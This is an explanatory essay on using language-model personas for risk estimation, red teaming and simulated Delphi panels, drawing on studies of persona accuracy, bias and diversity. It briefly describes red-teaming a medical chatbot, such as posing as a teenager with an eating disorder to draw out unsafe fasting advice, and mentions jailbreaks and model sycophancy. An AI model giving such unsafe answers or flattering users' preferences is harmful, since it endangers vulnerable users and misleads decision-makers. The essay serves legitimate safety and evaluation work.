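# Using AI personas for risk assessment and red teaming, and whether they are neutral

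## What persona emulation is, and what it would mean for it to be neutral

Persona emulation means having a language model answer as a particular person or role, such as a malware analyst, a worried parent or a rival government. That person or role is the persona, and the text that assigns it, usually placed before the task, is the persona prompt. The underlying model, which can play many personas, is the base model. People use persona emulation to estimate risks, to attack AI systems in search of flaws, and to argue the other side of a decision. Some of them also believe that personas are more neutral than the people who would otherwise do this work.

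Suppose a company has built a chatbot that advises users whether to see a doctor, based on the symptoms they describe. An employee asks a language model three times whether the company should release it, attaching the same test results each time and changing only the persona prompt.

As an emergency physician, the model might recommend waiting, because the tests include hardly any cases of meningitis and a wrong "it's probably a virus" could kill someone. As the parent of a toddler who lives two hours from the nearest clinic, it might recommend release, because parents now turn to a search engine at three in the morning. As a lawyer who defends makers of medical devices, it might recommend a release limited to adults, with every conversation kept on file and a fixed instruction to call an ambulance whenever someone mentions chest pain.

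These made-up answers show the appeal of using personas, since each contains a point that the other two lack and all three arrive within minutes. The physician is a simulated expert, a persona defined by its professional knowledge and asked for a judgement or an estimate. In a persona panel, someone asks several personas the same question and combines their answers. *Using AI to test business ideas and sharpen strategy*, an Australian government case study, describes a panel in daily use. Fifth Quadrant, a Sydney market research firm with a team of 15, could not afford a board of eminent advisers, so it built five AI ones. One is a "Chief Provocation Officer" whose job is to challenge consensus. Staff consult the panel about new markets and products, then make the decisions themselves.

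### How a persona prompt works

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and computes the probability of each possible next token, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). Software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. A persona prompt works because it is an early part of the sequence, and the probabilities of all later tokens depend on it.

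*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) gives the standard account of how a model emulates a persona. Training makes a model good at continuing text the way human-written text tends to continue. If the text opens by describing an emergency physician, the most plausible continuation is whatever readers would expect such a physician to say. The model draws on the characters in its training data, which includes novels, screenplays, biographies, interview transcripts and newspaper articles. The physician persona is therefore based partly on medical journals and probably partly on television drama, but not on any experience of its own working on a ward.

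In one of their examples, a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup is asked who the champions are. It will name France, the 2018 winner, as a well-informed person would have done in 2018. Similarly, a simulated physician will not know about an outbreak that began after training, or how one particular hospital handles phone calls at night, unless someone puts the facts into the prompt. Personas can also miss customs that few people write about. INSEAD Knowledge's *When Machines Argue* describes debating AI personas that missed features of Pakistani workplaces which a local personnel director pointed out.

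A short description also leaves most of the character open. Shanahan and his co-authors compare this to a game of twenty questions in which the model is supposed to have thought of an object but has not settled on one. If you ask it to reveal the object and then regenerate the reply, it will sometimes name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. In the same way, "an emergency physician" fits many possible physicians, some more cautious than others, and each run samples one of them, so a single run doesn't show how much their responses vary.

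Shanahan and colleagues were mostly describing models before fine-tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into a helpful assistant. (They use "base model" only for this earlier version.) They admit that they do not know how well their account applies to fine-tuned models, and nearly everyone who assigns personas today uses one.

More recently, *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) examined such models' internal activations, the numbers a network computes as it produces text. The study had three openly available models play 275 roles, ranging from consultant to ghost. For each role, it combined five persona prompts with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 answers, and averaged the activations over the answers that were sufficiently in character. This average placed each role at a point in a space, and only 4 to 19 directions in that space accounted for 70% of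 the variation between roles. The main direction ran from bards, ghosts and leviathans at one end to the default Assistant, the helpful character that developers train a chat model to present, at the other. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues found nearly the same directions when they fed the same answers through a version of one model from before its assistant training. That fits the role-play account, since it suggests that the range of characters comes from the original training text.

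Evaluator, reviewer, consultant and analyst personas have activations close to the Assistant's, and these are the roles people most want to assign in a risk assessment. Lu and colleagues also noticed that the models typically took on roles such as lawyer or researcher while still identifying themselves as an AI. A simulated expert may therefore be largely the default Assistant with a specialist vocabulary. This is an inference from distances between activations, and the expert's verdict could still differ from the Assistant's on a given question.

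In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) reached a compatible conclusion using a different method. They separated a small model's activations into features and compared the Assistant with four assigned personas: a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog called Poppy. All four kept a core of features associated with the Assistant and added features of their own as processing went on. Characters in stories that the model wrote lacked that core.

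Removing the persona does not make the model a neutral evaluator either. On the role-play account, a language model has no authentic voice, and the default Assistant is another character, which a company chose and trained for its own purposes.

### Assessing risks, and two kinds of red teaming

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) notes that risk is often defined as some product of a harm's severity and probability. Suppose the medical chatbot wrongly reassures a seriously ill user once in every 50,000 conversations. At a million conversations a month, that is 20 people, and the severity depends on how many of them are harmed by waiting. Risk assessment means finding such numbers and deciding whether they are acceptable.

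The company can test before release, but it cannot know the one-in-50,000 figure because test users are not real users. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) lists other quantities of this kind, such as the chance that a ransomware attack on a regional hospital succeeds, or the safety of a reactor that nobody has built. Practitioners ask experts to estimate these quantities. The established procedure is the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Experts separately give estimates and written reasons, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their estimates, usually over several rounds. The process is slow and expensive. Three rounds typically take three to four months, and one American assessment of five nuclear plants occupied several hundred experts over multiple years. Most organisations cannot pay for that, so their choice is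 often between simulated experts and no experts.

Red teaming means deliberately looking for weaknesses, but people use the term for two rather different activities.

Red teaming means attacking a system. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) defines it as using people or AI to explore a new system's risks in a structured way, and distinguishes manual, automated and mixed methods. A red teamer might approach the medical chatbot as a teenager hiding an eating disorder and ask how long it is safe to fast. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that draw an unsafe answer from the tested model. Practice varies widely. Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (2024) reports on a workshop where Hoda Heidari, a computer scientist at the university, compared six industry exercises.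 The red teams ranged from subject experts to members of the public to language models, and some organisations ran a single round while others ran repeated ones.

The other activity is arguing against a plan. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2026) describes people rigorously challenging an organisation's "plans, programmes, ideas, and assumptions". Alexandra Gerber served on such a team at US Central Command in 2012 and 2013. Gerber recalls in *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?* (2026) that the command's plans rested on the assumptions that Afghan forces would keep the Taliban from power once the international mission ended, and that Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would soon fall. The red team disputed both assumptions. Planners acknowledged the alternatives but had no process for turning them into formal plans. Gerber distinguishes this work from wargaming, which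 tests a plan against an opponent's moves. A plan can do well in a wargame even if it relies on a false belief about an ally.

An attacker looks for a message that gets the chatbot to recommend a dangerous dose, and produces a transcript that others can examine, though they may disagree about whether the answer was unsafe. A critic of the plan produces an argument, such as that frightened people may not read the warning at the top of the screen, and somebody has to judge how good it is. A slanted attacker therefore does harm mainly by leaving some attacks untried, while a slanted critic can also mislead people with the arguments it makes.

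### The claim that personas are more neutral than people

The case for neutrality is strongest when a language model is compared with the people in the chatbot company. The reviewer who would otherwise assess the release has a manager, a bonus, and friends who spent two years building the product. A language model has no career to protect and belongs to no faction. It can be prompted to argue for release and then against it, without having to believe either position or losing friends over it. It also leaves a record, so an outsider who has the persona prompt, the evidence and the name of the model can run the assessment again with one input changed and see what happens, which is impossible with a committee meeting.

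Angie Low, a finance professor who studies corporate boards, comes close to this in Nanyang Business School's *What if AI sits on the board of directors?* (2026). Low argues that algorithms lack the personal egos and political agendas of human directors, and do not face the social pressure that makes directors reluctant to challenge management. Forrest Woolley and Richard McConnell, who teach at the US Army's staff college, go further in Small Wars Journal's *The Case for Engineering an AI Partner for Intellectual Honesty* (2026). They want an AI "Chief Skeptic", which they call "incorruptible". They claim that during the managers' debate before the 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger, such a system would have demanded the probability of catastrophic failure, given the temperature data on the seals.

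Research on people supports the point about taking any side. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites findings that people who play devil's advocate struggle to argue for what they do not believe, and that their colleagues may dislike them for it. The paper presents AI agents as a promising substitute. Online Journalism Blog's *4 ways you can 'role play' with AI* (2025) recommends role play to journalists partly because it counterbalances human cognitive biases, and offers prompts for a devil's advocate and a hostile critic.

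Researchers who use models as judges make much the same argument. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) defends its panel of model judges by saying that they stay consistent over thousands of evaluations and do not tire. It also suggests that a model that isn't easily swayed by rhetoric can be a "more impartial arbiter".

Barrett and colleagues wanted estimates of confidence in a safety argument that were "as reproducible, transparent and as non-subjective as possible", and they proposed a Delphi panel of simulated experts to produce them. Lorenz and Fritz add that each simulated estimate comes with its rationale and revision history, so an analyst can remove a piece of evidence and see how much the estimate depended on it.

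Several of these people hedge. Low says that AI outputs can reflect biases. Online Journalism Blog warns that models tend to be sycophantic and gullible, and advises giving them a sceptical personality to compensate. Sycophancy would undermine a persona's neutrality. If a model leans towards what the user seems to want, the employee who hopes to launch in spring brings the company's interest back in through the wording of the question.

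Brandon Hutcheson, a technology executive who placed an AI adviser in a family company's board meetings, rejects the idea of a neutral referee. In *The AI director that never cast a vote* (2026), published by New Zealand's Institute of Directors, he traces human bias to factors such as self-interest and reputation, and AI bias to training data, design and the objectives developers set. Removing the human sources of bias does not remove the sources of AI bias.

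### Four senses of neutral

Much of the disagreement comes from packing several properties into one word.

An evaluator is impartial if they have no stake in the result. A product manager whose bonus depends on launching the medical chatbot in spring is not impartial about it, even if the manager is honest.

Balanced error means that mistakes do not lean systematically in one direction. Suppose an evaluator estimates, before release, how often each of ten chatbots will give dangerous advice, and the true rates later become known. The errors balance if five estimates were too high and five were too low by similar amounts, but not if all ten were too low, even by a little.

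An evaluator is invariant if details irrelevant to the question do not change its answer. If the physician persona recommends waiting under the name Emily Clarke and releasing under the name Chidi Okafor, with nothing else different, it is not invariant. A persona swap test checks for this by repeating a task with one such detail changed. Someone has to decide which details are irrelevant, which is not always easy because the purpose of a panel is for personas to make a difference. For example, the parent persona's answer may reasonably depend on the parent's distance from a clinic, but not on the parent's name.

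Even coverage means representing opposing views equally well. A panel lacks it if it produces three careful pages on why the company should delay a release, but only one weak paragraph for going ahead, which no real supporter would endorse.

An evaluator can have one of these properties and lack another. A bathroom scale that reads two kilograms light has no stake in anyone's weight and works the same way for everyone, but its errors all run in one direction. The product manager with the bonus has a stake in the decision but may still have an excellent forecasting record. Two opposing lawyers are both partisan, yet together they can cover a dispute evenly. Even coverage can also prevent balanced error. If the evidence strongly favours delay, and the company gives each side an equally able advocate and averages their estimates, the result will be too favourable to release. None of the four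 properties guarantees a correct judgement. A coin toss is impartial and invariant, but it gives no information about whether a medical chatbot is safe to release.

These distinctions narrow the case for neutral personas. A persona has no career or faction, which is a decent argument for impartiality, but the employee who writes the persona prompts and picks which answers to pass on still has a stake. A model can take any side, which makes even coverage possible but does not guarantee it, since its arguments for one side may be much stronger than for the other. Neither point is a reason to expect balanced error or invariance, which can only be established by measuring a given model. The record gives an outsider who can rerun the procedure a way to catch a slant, but it is not a form of neutrality, because a slanted procedure will usually produce slanted results again.

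## Choosing and writing the personas

Whoever chooses and describes the personas can bias the exercise before the model writes anything. Suppose a hospital wants to know how likely ransomware is to shut down its systems next year. (Ransomware encrypts a victim's files, and the attackers demand money for the key.) The head of IT could ask a model directly or ask five simulated security experts.

The head of IT might use expert personas to get a more accurate estimate than the plain model would give, or to get more varied answers, with considerations that a single plain question would miss. People often confuse these aims, but a panel can achieve one without the other. If the true chance is 5%, five personas whose estimates range from 20% to 60% are varied but all wrong. Five personas that all estimate 5% are accurate, but four of them are redundant. Evidence that personas make a model's answers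 more varied is therefore no reason to trust any of those answers, and a varied panel can still be useful even if the personas don't improve accuracy.

### Which perspectives the decision needs

It is easy to simulate whoever would normally attend the meeting, but that reproduces the meeting's blind spots. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, start from the risk instead. They split it by actor, target and vector (the route of attack) and choose the most relevant combinations. For the hospital, one combination might be a small criminal gang, a 300-bed hospital and a remote-access server that nobody has updated. They then estimate four quantities for each scenario, which multiply to give the expected harm:

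*harm per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success*

This scheme was designed for estimating risks, but it also helps to show which perspectives a panel lacks. An analyst who follows criminal gangs can help estimate the first two quantities, and a network defender can help with the third. The damage depends on how long the wards can run on paper charts and how far ambulances would have to drive to another hospital, which a security specialist is unlikely to know.

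### Whether expert personas are more accurate

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Persona Simulation in Opinion Prediction with GPT-4.1* (2026) lists demographic personas, characters, and personas modelled on individuals. People writing personas for a risk assessment usually define them by expertise, and several teams have tested whether that makes a model's answers more accurate.

In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) tested nine open models from 2022 to 2024 on 2,410 multiple-choice exam questions. They asked each question with 162 different roles, such as lawyer or mother, and with no role. No role significantly improved accuracy over using none, and some reduced it. Matching the role to the subject, such as a lawyer for law questions, raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points compared with a mismatched role. Picking the best role for each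 question in hindsight would have raised accuracy considerably, though some of that gain was probably luck, given 162 tries at each multiple-choice question. The classifiers they trained to pick the best role did little better than choosing at random.

*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reports slightly better results for nine open models on 27 tasks. Depending on the model and the kind of expert, an expert persona did not significantly hurt performance in 78% to 100% of tasks. That is a low bar, because it includes tasks where the persona made no difference. Llama-3.1-70B had the best result, improving on 37% of tasks when the persona had a fairly specific field, such as ancient history.

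Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, tested models on exam questions from the same collection that Zheng and colleagues used. Accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a minimal expert one. In one example, a small model correctly gave the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice (35 in 36), but got it wrong with a mathematician's persona. Hu and colleagues suggest that the persona pushes a model towards following instructions and away from recalling facts. Expert personas also raised the scores that another model gave for writing and for well-structured answers. An expert persona could therefore make a risk memo look more professional but less likely to be right.

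They also tested two small reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Almost any persona, relevant or not, improved these models' scores on reasoning, coding and science, so the improvement did not come from the personas' expertise.

A risk estimate is more like a forecast than an exam answer. In *Prompting for Policy*, Iadisernia and Camassa (2025) had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, answer 50 quarterly rounds of the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters as 2,368 different economics personas. They also ran each round 100 times without a persona. The average error with and without personas differed by 0.01 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.31). The model was about as accurate as the human panel either way.

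The personas' forecasts hardly varied, either. In the typical round, their forecasts of next year's inflation had a standard deviation of 0.04 percentage points, against 0.24 for the human forecasters. But Iadisernia and Camassa had kept only personas that a model rated as neutral, and had thrown out any that were "skeptical of" or "optimistic about" something. Economists disagree partly because they hold such views, so the filter may have removed much of the variety.

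Two results suggest otherwise. Iadisernia and Camassa cite an earlier simulation of the equivalent American survey, in which Hansen and colleagues built personas by hand from real forecasters' education, employers and job titles. Accuracy dropped measurably when they removed those personas. *How AI Forecasts AI Jobs* (2025) reports that practical roles such as an HR manager forecast changes in the labour market better than speculative ones, and that some combinations of two personas had lower errors than either alone. The choice of persona can evidently affect a forecast, though a persona that forecasts better than another may not forecast better than no persona.

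On balance, assigning a job title is a poor way to improve accuracy. If the head of IT wants one good number, asking the question without a persona is a sensible default, and collecting evidence to put in the prompt is a better use of time. Most of these tests used open models far weaker than the best of late 2026, so the exact figures may not apply to those models.

There is better evidence that personas add variety. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2024) compared 162 personas with 30 rewordings of "a helpful assistant", because any change of wording shifts a model's answers a little. The personas produced more variation than the rewordings in all seven models and on all five sets of questions. The effect may be modest for risk estimates. When Lorenz and Fritz ran five security personas on the same model, the personas' first-round estimates differed by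 2.4 percentage points per task. Estimates from the same persona on two different models differed by 4.8 points, twice as much.

### Demographics, ideology, motive and method

Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, asked how much a model could possibly learn from a person's characteristics. They took ten sets of human judgements, such as how toxic a tweet is or how polite an email is, for which researchers had recorded facts about each rater. For each set they calculated the share of the variation in ratings that those facts explain:

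*R² = variance from rater characteristics ÷ (variance from rater characteristics + variance from the texts + unexplained variance)*

People's characteristics explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variation in their ratings. They explained 72% of the variation in votes in the 2012 American presidential election, but those characteristics included political attitudes as well as age and sex. If someone's age, sex and education are almost no help in predicting how they would rate an email, a model cannot work out the rating from them either. Hu and Collier's results with language models from 2023 fit this pattern. On survey questions, one of the best models captured 81% of the variation that a simple regression could explain, but where the characteristics explained less than 10% of the variation, the models often captured none of it.

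Judging a ransomware risk is probably more like rating an email than like voting, so telling the model that its compliance officer is a 54-year-old woman from Leeds is unlikely to improve the estimate and may introduce stereotypes. Demographic personas make more sense when the hospital wants to know how different patients would react to a shutdown. The answers then need to match what those patients would really say, and Hu and Collier advise checking them against real people first. They are less strict about personas that only need to make the output more diverse.

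Personas based on ideology can still mislead, although ideology looks like a safer basis because it predicts votes so well. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) describes models that played real politicians and used details of their lives to argue plausibly for positions they had not taken. A persona defined by its motive could mislead in the same way. A simulated extortionist who wants to be paid quickly can give equally fluent explanations of why gangs target hospitals and why they avoid them. The analyst needs case records to tell which explanation is right.

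A persona can also be defined by how it reasons. In one test, Lorenz and Fritz replaced their five security-expert personas with five identical "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records, described as reasoning carefully about probabilities. The panel's average estimates changed by 3.0 percentage points with GPT-5.1 and 1.9 with Claude Opus 4.1, both 2025 models. Two panels of human experts had differed by 16.6 points on the same questions. Nobody knows the true values, so the test cannot show which simulated panel was more accurate, and the panels may have reached similar averages through different arguments. Still, the small change suggests that the specialists' job histories had little influence on the final numbers.

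### How much detail to give

More detail seems to strengthen whatever effect a persona already has. In Hu and colleagues' tests, a long expert description cut exam accuracy further, to 66.3%. They also tested a safety monitor persona against jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its rules. With no persona, the model refused 53.2% of them. A short description of the monitor raised that rate by 8.9 percentage points, and a long one raised it by 17.7.

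Short persona descriptions appear to produce as much variety as detailed ones. Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025), in *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, gave models 100 creative-writing tasks and 100 detailed personas, then cut each persona down to its opening clause, so that "A PR manager with insights into public relations strategy" became "a PR manager". They measured repetition by how far a compression program could shrink the answers, so a lower compression ratio means more varied wording. For Llama-3.3-70B, the ratio was 2.77 without personas and 2.71 with either the long or the short ones. With a word limit and no persona, it was 2.57, perhaps partly because short texts tend to score better on such measures. The ratio measures only variety of wording, and differently worded answers can still make the same point.

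Irrelevant details in a persona can make a model less accurate. Luz de Araujo and colleagues told models that their name was Gustavo or Yumi, or that their favourite colour was green, and then gave them the same 27 tasks. Accuracy fell by almost 30 percentage points in the worst case. Their measure uses the most damaging name or colour for each task, so the typical drop is smaller, but details like these should not lower accuracy at all. Adding instructions to counteract the problem worked only for the largest models. Analysts should be able to say what each detail is meant to change, and should delete any detail they can't justify this way.

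### Who writes the description

The obvious person to write the personas is the analyst, who knows the question but may also have a preferred answer. A model can write hundreds of descriptions in minutes. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests how using model-written personas affects the results.

Li and colleagues generated about a million personas with six open models and had them vote in simulated presidential elections. The simplest personas contained only age, sex, race and state, sampled from US census data. In the next version, a model added facts such as income and occupation, choosing from fixed categories. A further version also included subjective traits such as political views and hobbies, and in the freest version the model wrote a whole life story. The census-only personas came closest to the real results. The more the model had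 written, the further the vote shifted to the left, until in one 2024 simulation the Democrats won every state.

The drift went beyond politics. Personas with more model-written text were also more likely to prefer a greener, more expensive car to a cheap one, and *La La Land* to *Transformers*. Their descriptions also became more positive. Each step added more detail and more of the model's own writing, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effects of the two. Even so, a hospital that lets a model invent a panel of five people to assess a ransomware attack should check whether their descriptions are too positive for that task.

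Another option is to ask the people portrayed. The hospital's compliance officer could correct a description that gets the job wrong, though people can also describe themselves too favorably. The personas that helped in Hansen and colleagues' simulation came from real forecasters' records, which gives some indirect support for starting from facts about real people.

### First person, third person or interview

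Most persona prompts address the model directly ("You are a threat analyst"). Others use the third person ("Think of a threat analyst") or an interview, in which the persona has already answered a question or two about itself and the model continues. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) compared these formats using five open models and 15 combinations of race and gender. It also varied how the prompt conveyed the group, for example with "a Hispanic woman" or with a surname such as "Ms. Garcia".

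The third person differed little from direct address overall, while interviews and surnames both produced less stereotyped self-descriptions. For example, when an English prompt addressed OLMo-2-32B directly and named the group, 72% of the model's self-descriptions for Hispanic personas were not in English. In the interview format, all of them were in English. Interviews also brought the best-performing model's survey answers closer to those of real Americans. When the prompt named the group, the average distance fell from 0.14 to 0.12, compared with 0.25 for random answers.

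Surnames improved these portrayals, but Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that names made models worse at factual tasks. These findings are compatible because the first is about how a model portrays a group and the second is about whether it answers correctly. A name may therefore be worth including in a simulated patient survey but not in a simulated malware analysis.

For factual questions, the format matters less. Zheng and colleagues found that "You are talking to a lawyer" gave only slightly more accurate answers than "You are a lawyer". The persona's position can matter too. Hu and colleagues found that models trained to heed the system prompt, a block of instructions that comes before the user's message, gained more and lost less from a persona placed there.

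### Five personas for a hospital

The five security personas that Lorenz and Fritz adapted come from *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). The first column below gives only their job titles, and the next two add a background and a way of reasoning, adjusted here for the hospital.

| Job title | Background | Way of reasoning | What it might notice |
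|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive security specialist | Ten years monitoring networks for intrusions | Follows the attack step by step and asks where defenders could detect it | Nobody watches the alerts at night |
| Malware analyst | Worked in an anti-virus laboratory | Starts from what the malicious code must do and builds up | The old scanners run software that the malware can encrypt |
| AI security researcher | PhD in computer science | Asks what a language model would add at each stage of the attack | AI speeds up the phishing emails but not the ransom negotiation |
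| Threat intelligence analyst | Former intelligence officer | Starts from what known gangs have done | Gangs have attacked similar hospitals nearby |
| Compliance officer | Holds professional security certificates | Checks each safeguard against a standard and asks if it works | The hospital has backups but has never tried restoring them |

The bare title mostly sets the topic and vocabulary. The background is meant to steer the model towards a particular kind of source, such as incident reports or malware studies, although it supplies no facts about this hospital. The way of reasoning is meant to change the order of work, and it is probably the most useful addition because it tells the model what to do. Written out in full, the fourth persona might read:

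> You are a threat intelligence analyst and a former intelligence officer. First state how often known gangs have attacked hospitals of this size. Then adjust that figure for anything in the evidence below that makes this hospital different, and explain each adjustment.

Given Lorenz and Fritz's results, the hospital should expect the additions to change the arguments more than the numbers. It can easily check this by asking the same question several times in each of three ways: with no persona, with the bare titles and with the full descriptions.

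The published versions also have a line headed "Bias", which is best left out when it tells the persona which way to lean. The AI researcher's line only describes an area of knowledge, but the defender's prescribes "conservative estimates on attacker capabilities", and the compliance officer's makes that persona "risk-averse". Directions like these undermine balanced error, because the estimate then partly reflects the analyst's instruction. It is better to tell the defender where to look and let the evidence determine the estimate.

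A panel can easily miss a perspective. The fifth persona in the published list is headed "Security Software Developer", but its name and description belong to a compliance officer, so the panel has no developer. It also has no one from a hospital ward. The head of IT should add a sixth persona, such as a senior nurse who starts from what each ward needs in the first hour without computers.

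## Estimating a risk with a panel of simulated experts

Once the six personas are written, the hospital can ask them for a numerical estimate of the risk. A simulated Delphi panel works much like a human one, except that a language model plays every part, including the facilitator's. The steps below are Lorenz and Fritz's, applied to the hospital.

### The procedure, step by step

1. Define the quantity. "Our ransomware risk" is too vague to estimate. "The chance that one attempt by an established gang encrypts our patient records, given our present defences" is usable, because it states what the panel should take for granted.
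2. Assemble the evidence. The analyst writes a briefing that covers the network, recent attacks on similar hospitals and the state of the backups. Every persona gets the same briefing.
3. Assign the personas. The system prompt explains the Delphi process, describes the persona and sets the format of the answer. The question and the evidence go in the user's message.
4. Collect separate estimates. Each persona gives a best estimate, a plausible range and its reasons, without seeing the other answers.
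5. Circulate an anonymous summary. A further copy of the model acts as mediator. It reports the spread of the estimates and the main arguments for higher and lower values, without attributing them to anyone or recommending a number.
6. Ask for revisions. Each persona reads the summary, then keeps or changes its estimate and explains why.
7. Aggregate the final estimates into one.

In Lorenz and Fritz's notation, the estimate of persona *j* in round *r* is

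*q̂ⱼ⁽ʳ⁾ = M(Q, E, πⱼ, F⁽ʳ⁻¹⁾)*

where *M* is the base model, *Q* the quantity, *E* the evidence, *πⱼ* the persona and *F⁽ʳ⁻¹⁾* the summary of the previous round, which is empty in round one. An analyst can change any of these and hold the rest fixed. For example, the hospital could add a successful backup test to *E*, run the panel again and see how far the estimates fall. The formula also shows how little separates the panellists. In the first round they share everything except *πⱼ*, whereas human experts arrive with different things in their heads.

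Suppose the six final estimates are 8%, 10%, 10%, 12%, 15% and 35%. The mean is 15% and the median is 11%. Lorenz and Fritz use the mean for single-figure estimates such as probabilities, and the median for skewed quantities, where one very large estimate would dominate the mean. Someone should still read the outlier's reasons first, because if the 35% came from the only persona to raise the possibility that nobody has ever tried restoring the backups, the median would give almost no weight to the most useful answer.

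The analyst must also decide whether personas should remember their earlier answers when they answer related questions. Memory keeps the estimates consistent with each other, but it also lets a mistake in an early answer spread to later ones. As a precaution, Murray and colleagues use models as estimators only after comparing the models' results with those of human experts.

### Accuracy on questions with known answers

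Nobody can look up the chance that an attack on this hospital would succeed, so Lorenz and Fritz started with similar questions that have published answers. They used three benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, that measure how well AI agents (language models that can run software) do security work. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles. In CyberGym, agents try to exploit 1,507 known vulnerabilities. BountyBench has separate scores for detecting, exploiting and patching flaws in real systems.

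In each test, Lorenz and Fritz hid one success rate, showed five security personas the remaining rates with descriptions of the agents, and averaged the personas' estimates of the hidden rate. A correlation of 1 would mean the estimates rose and fell exactly in line with the true rates. The errors are averages in percentage points.

| Base model | BountyBench: correlation, error | Cybench: correlation, error | CyberGym: correlation, error |
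|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.97, 5.7 | 0.97, 4.5 | 0.91, 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.95, 6.1 | 0.98, 4.9 | 0.93, 4.9 |
| GLM-5 | 0.96, 6.3 | 0.97, 4.2 | 0.94, 5.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.96, 5.9 | 0.98, 4.0 | 0.92, 5.8 |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 0.94, 7.3 | 0.74, 10.8 | 0.86, 6.0 |
| No model: average of the other agents | error 12.3 | error 20.0 | error 16.7 |

These are good results, and two of the three open models matched the study's two frontier models, GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1. But the BountyBench correlations overstate the panels' skill. Agents detected at most 12.5% of the flaws but patched between 25% and 90% of them, so anyone who knows that patching is easier than detecting will get a high correlation. Guessing the average for each type of task gives a correlation of 0.79. Within a single type of task, the panels' correlation was about 0.71.

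Accuracy fell sharply when Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the agents and benchmarks and left only the numbers. The correlation dropped from 0.97 to −0.22 on Cybench, from 0.92 to −0.40 on CyberGym, and from 0.71 to 0.30 within BountyBench's task types. Negative correlations can arise because hiding a high score lowers the average of the rest, so a panel that guesses near that average will guess low when the hidden score is high. Describing the benchmark hardly helped, while restoring the agents' names recovered most of the accuracy.

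The panels were evidently using what the base model knew about particular AI systems, and probably not just reciting published scores. When Lorenz and Fritz asked for the Cybench scores from memory, GPT-5.1 was off by 18.9 points and Opus 4.1 by 13.4, roughly three to four times the panels' errors. One persona used the more sensible method of comparing models. It put GPT-4o at around 30% because it judged that model weaker than two Claude models, at 38% and 60%, and stronger than o3-mini, at 22.5%. But this method needs known results for similar cases, and the hospital doesn't have a list of 20 comparable hospitals with their rates of successful attack.

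The test used a single round, so it did not measure whether the summary and revisions help. Every panel had personas, so the test also can't show what the personas contributed. The plausible ranges were too narrow to trust as they stand, since they contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

### Agreement with human experts

When a quantity has no known answer, researchers usually compare the simulated experts' estimates with those of a panel of people. Lorenz and Fritz reran three human studies with simulated experts.

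Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) ran a two-hour workshop about malware, described in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. They told security experts that a criminal group attacking a large company has a 25% chance of creating working malware without AI, then asked how a language model would change that chance. The experts worked in two separate groups and saw five Cybench puzzles of increasing difficulty. For each one, they assumed it was the hardest the model could solve, and had seven and a half minutes to read and estimate, five to discuss and two and a half to revise their estimate.

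These two human panels differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1 differed from the higher panel by 5.0 points and Opus 4.1 by 12.8, so both models were closer to the higher panel than the lower panel was. GPT-5.1 must therefore have been at least 11.6 points from the lower panel. Opus 4.1 was probably further still, because it generally gave higher estimates than even the higher panel. The human panels were also very small. Seven people answered every question, and Murray and colleagues discarded the responses of two experts who had misread what was asked.

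A simulated panel could agree perfectly with experts and still give a wrong estimate. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compares predictions with the results of a randomised trial of whether language models help novices do laboratory work. Of the novices who had both a model and the internet, 5.2% succeeded. The median superforecaster had predicted 16% and the median virologist 40%. A simulated panel that reproduced the virologists' predictions exactly would have overestimated the success rate by a factor of nearly eight.

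### Nine experts beside five personas

The ransomware study that supplied the hospital's security personas used both kinds of panel on the same problem. Murray and colleagues approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each made 50 estimates, covering ten parts of a ransomware attack at five levels of AI ability. They then discussed their answers in an online workshop and revised them.

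For the simulated panel, Murray and colleagues ran the five personas on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each persona followed a fixed sequence set by the prompt: break a benchmark task into the steps needed to solve it, judge how difficult those steps are, make a first estimate, consider what the estimate's range implies, and give a final answer.

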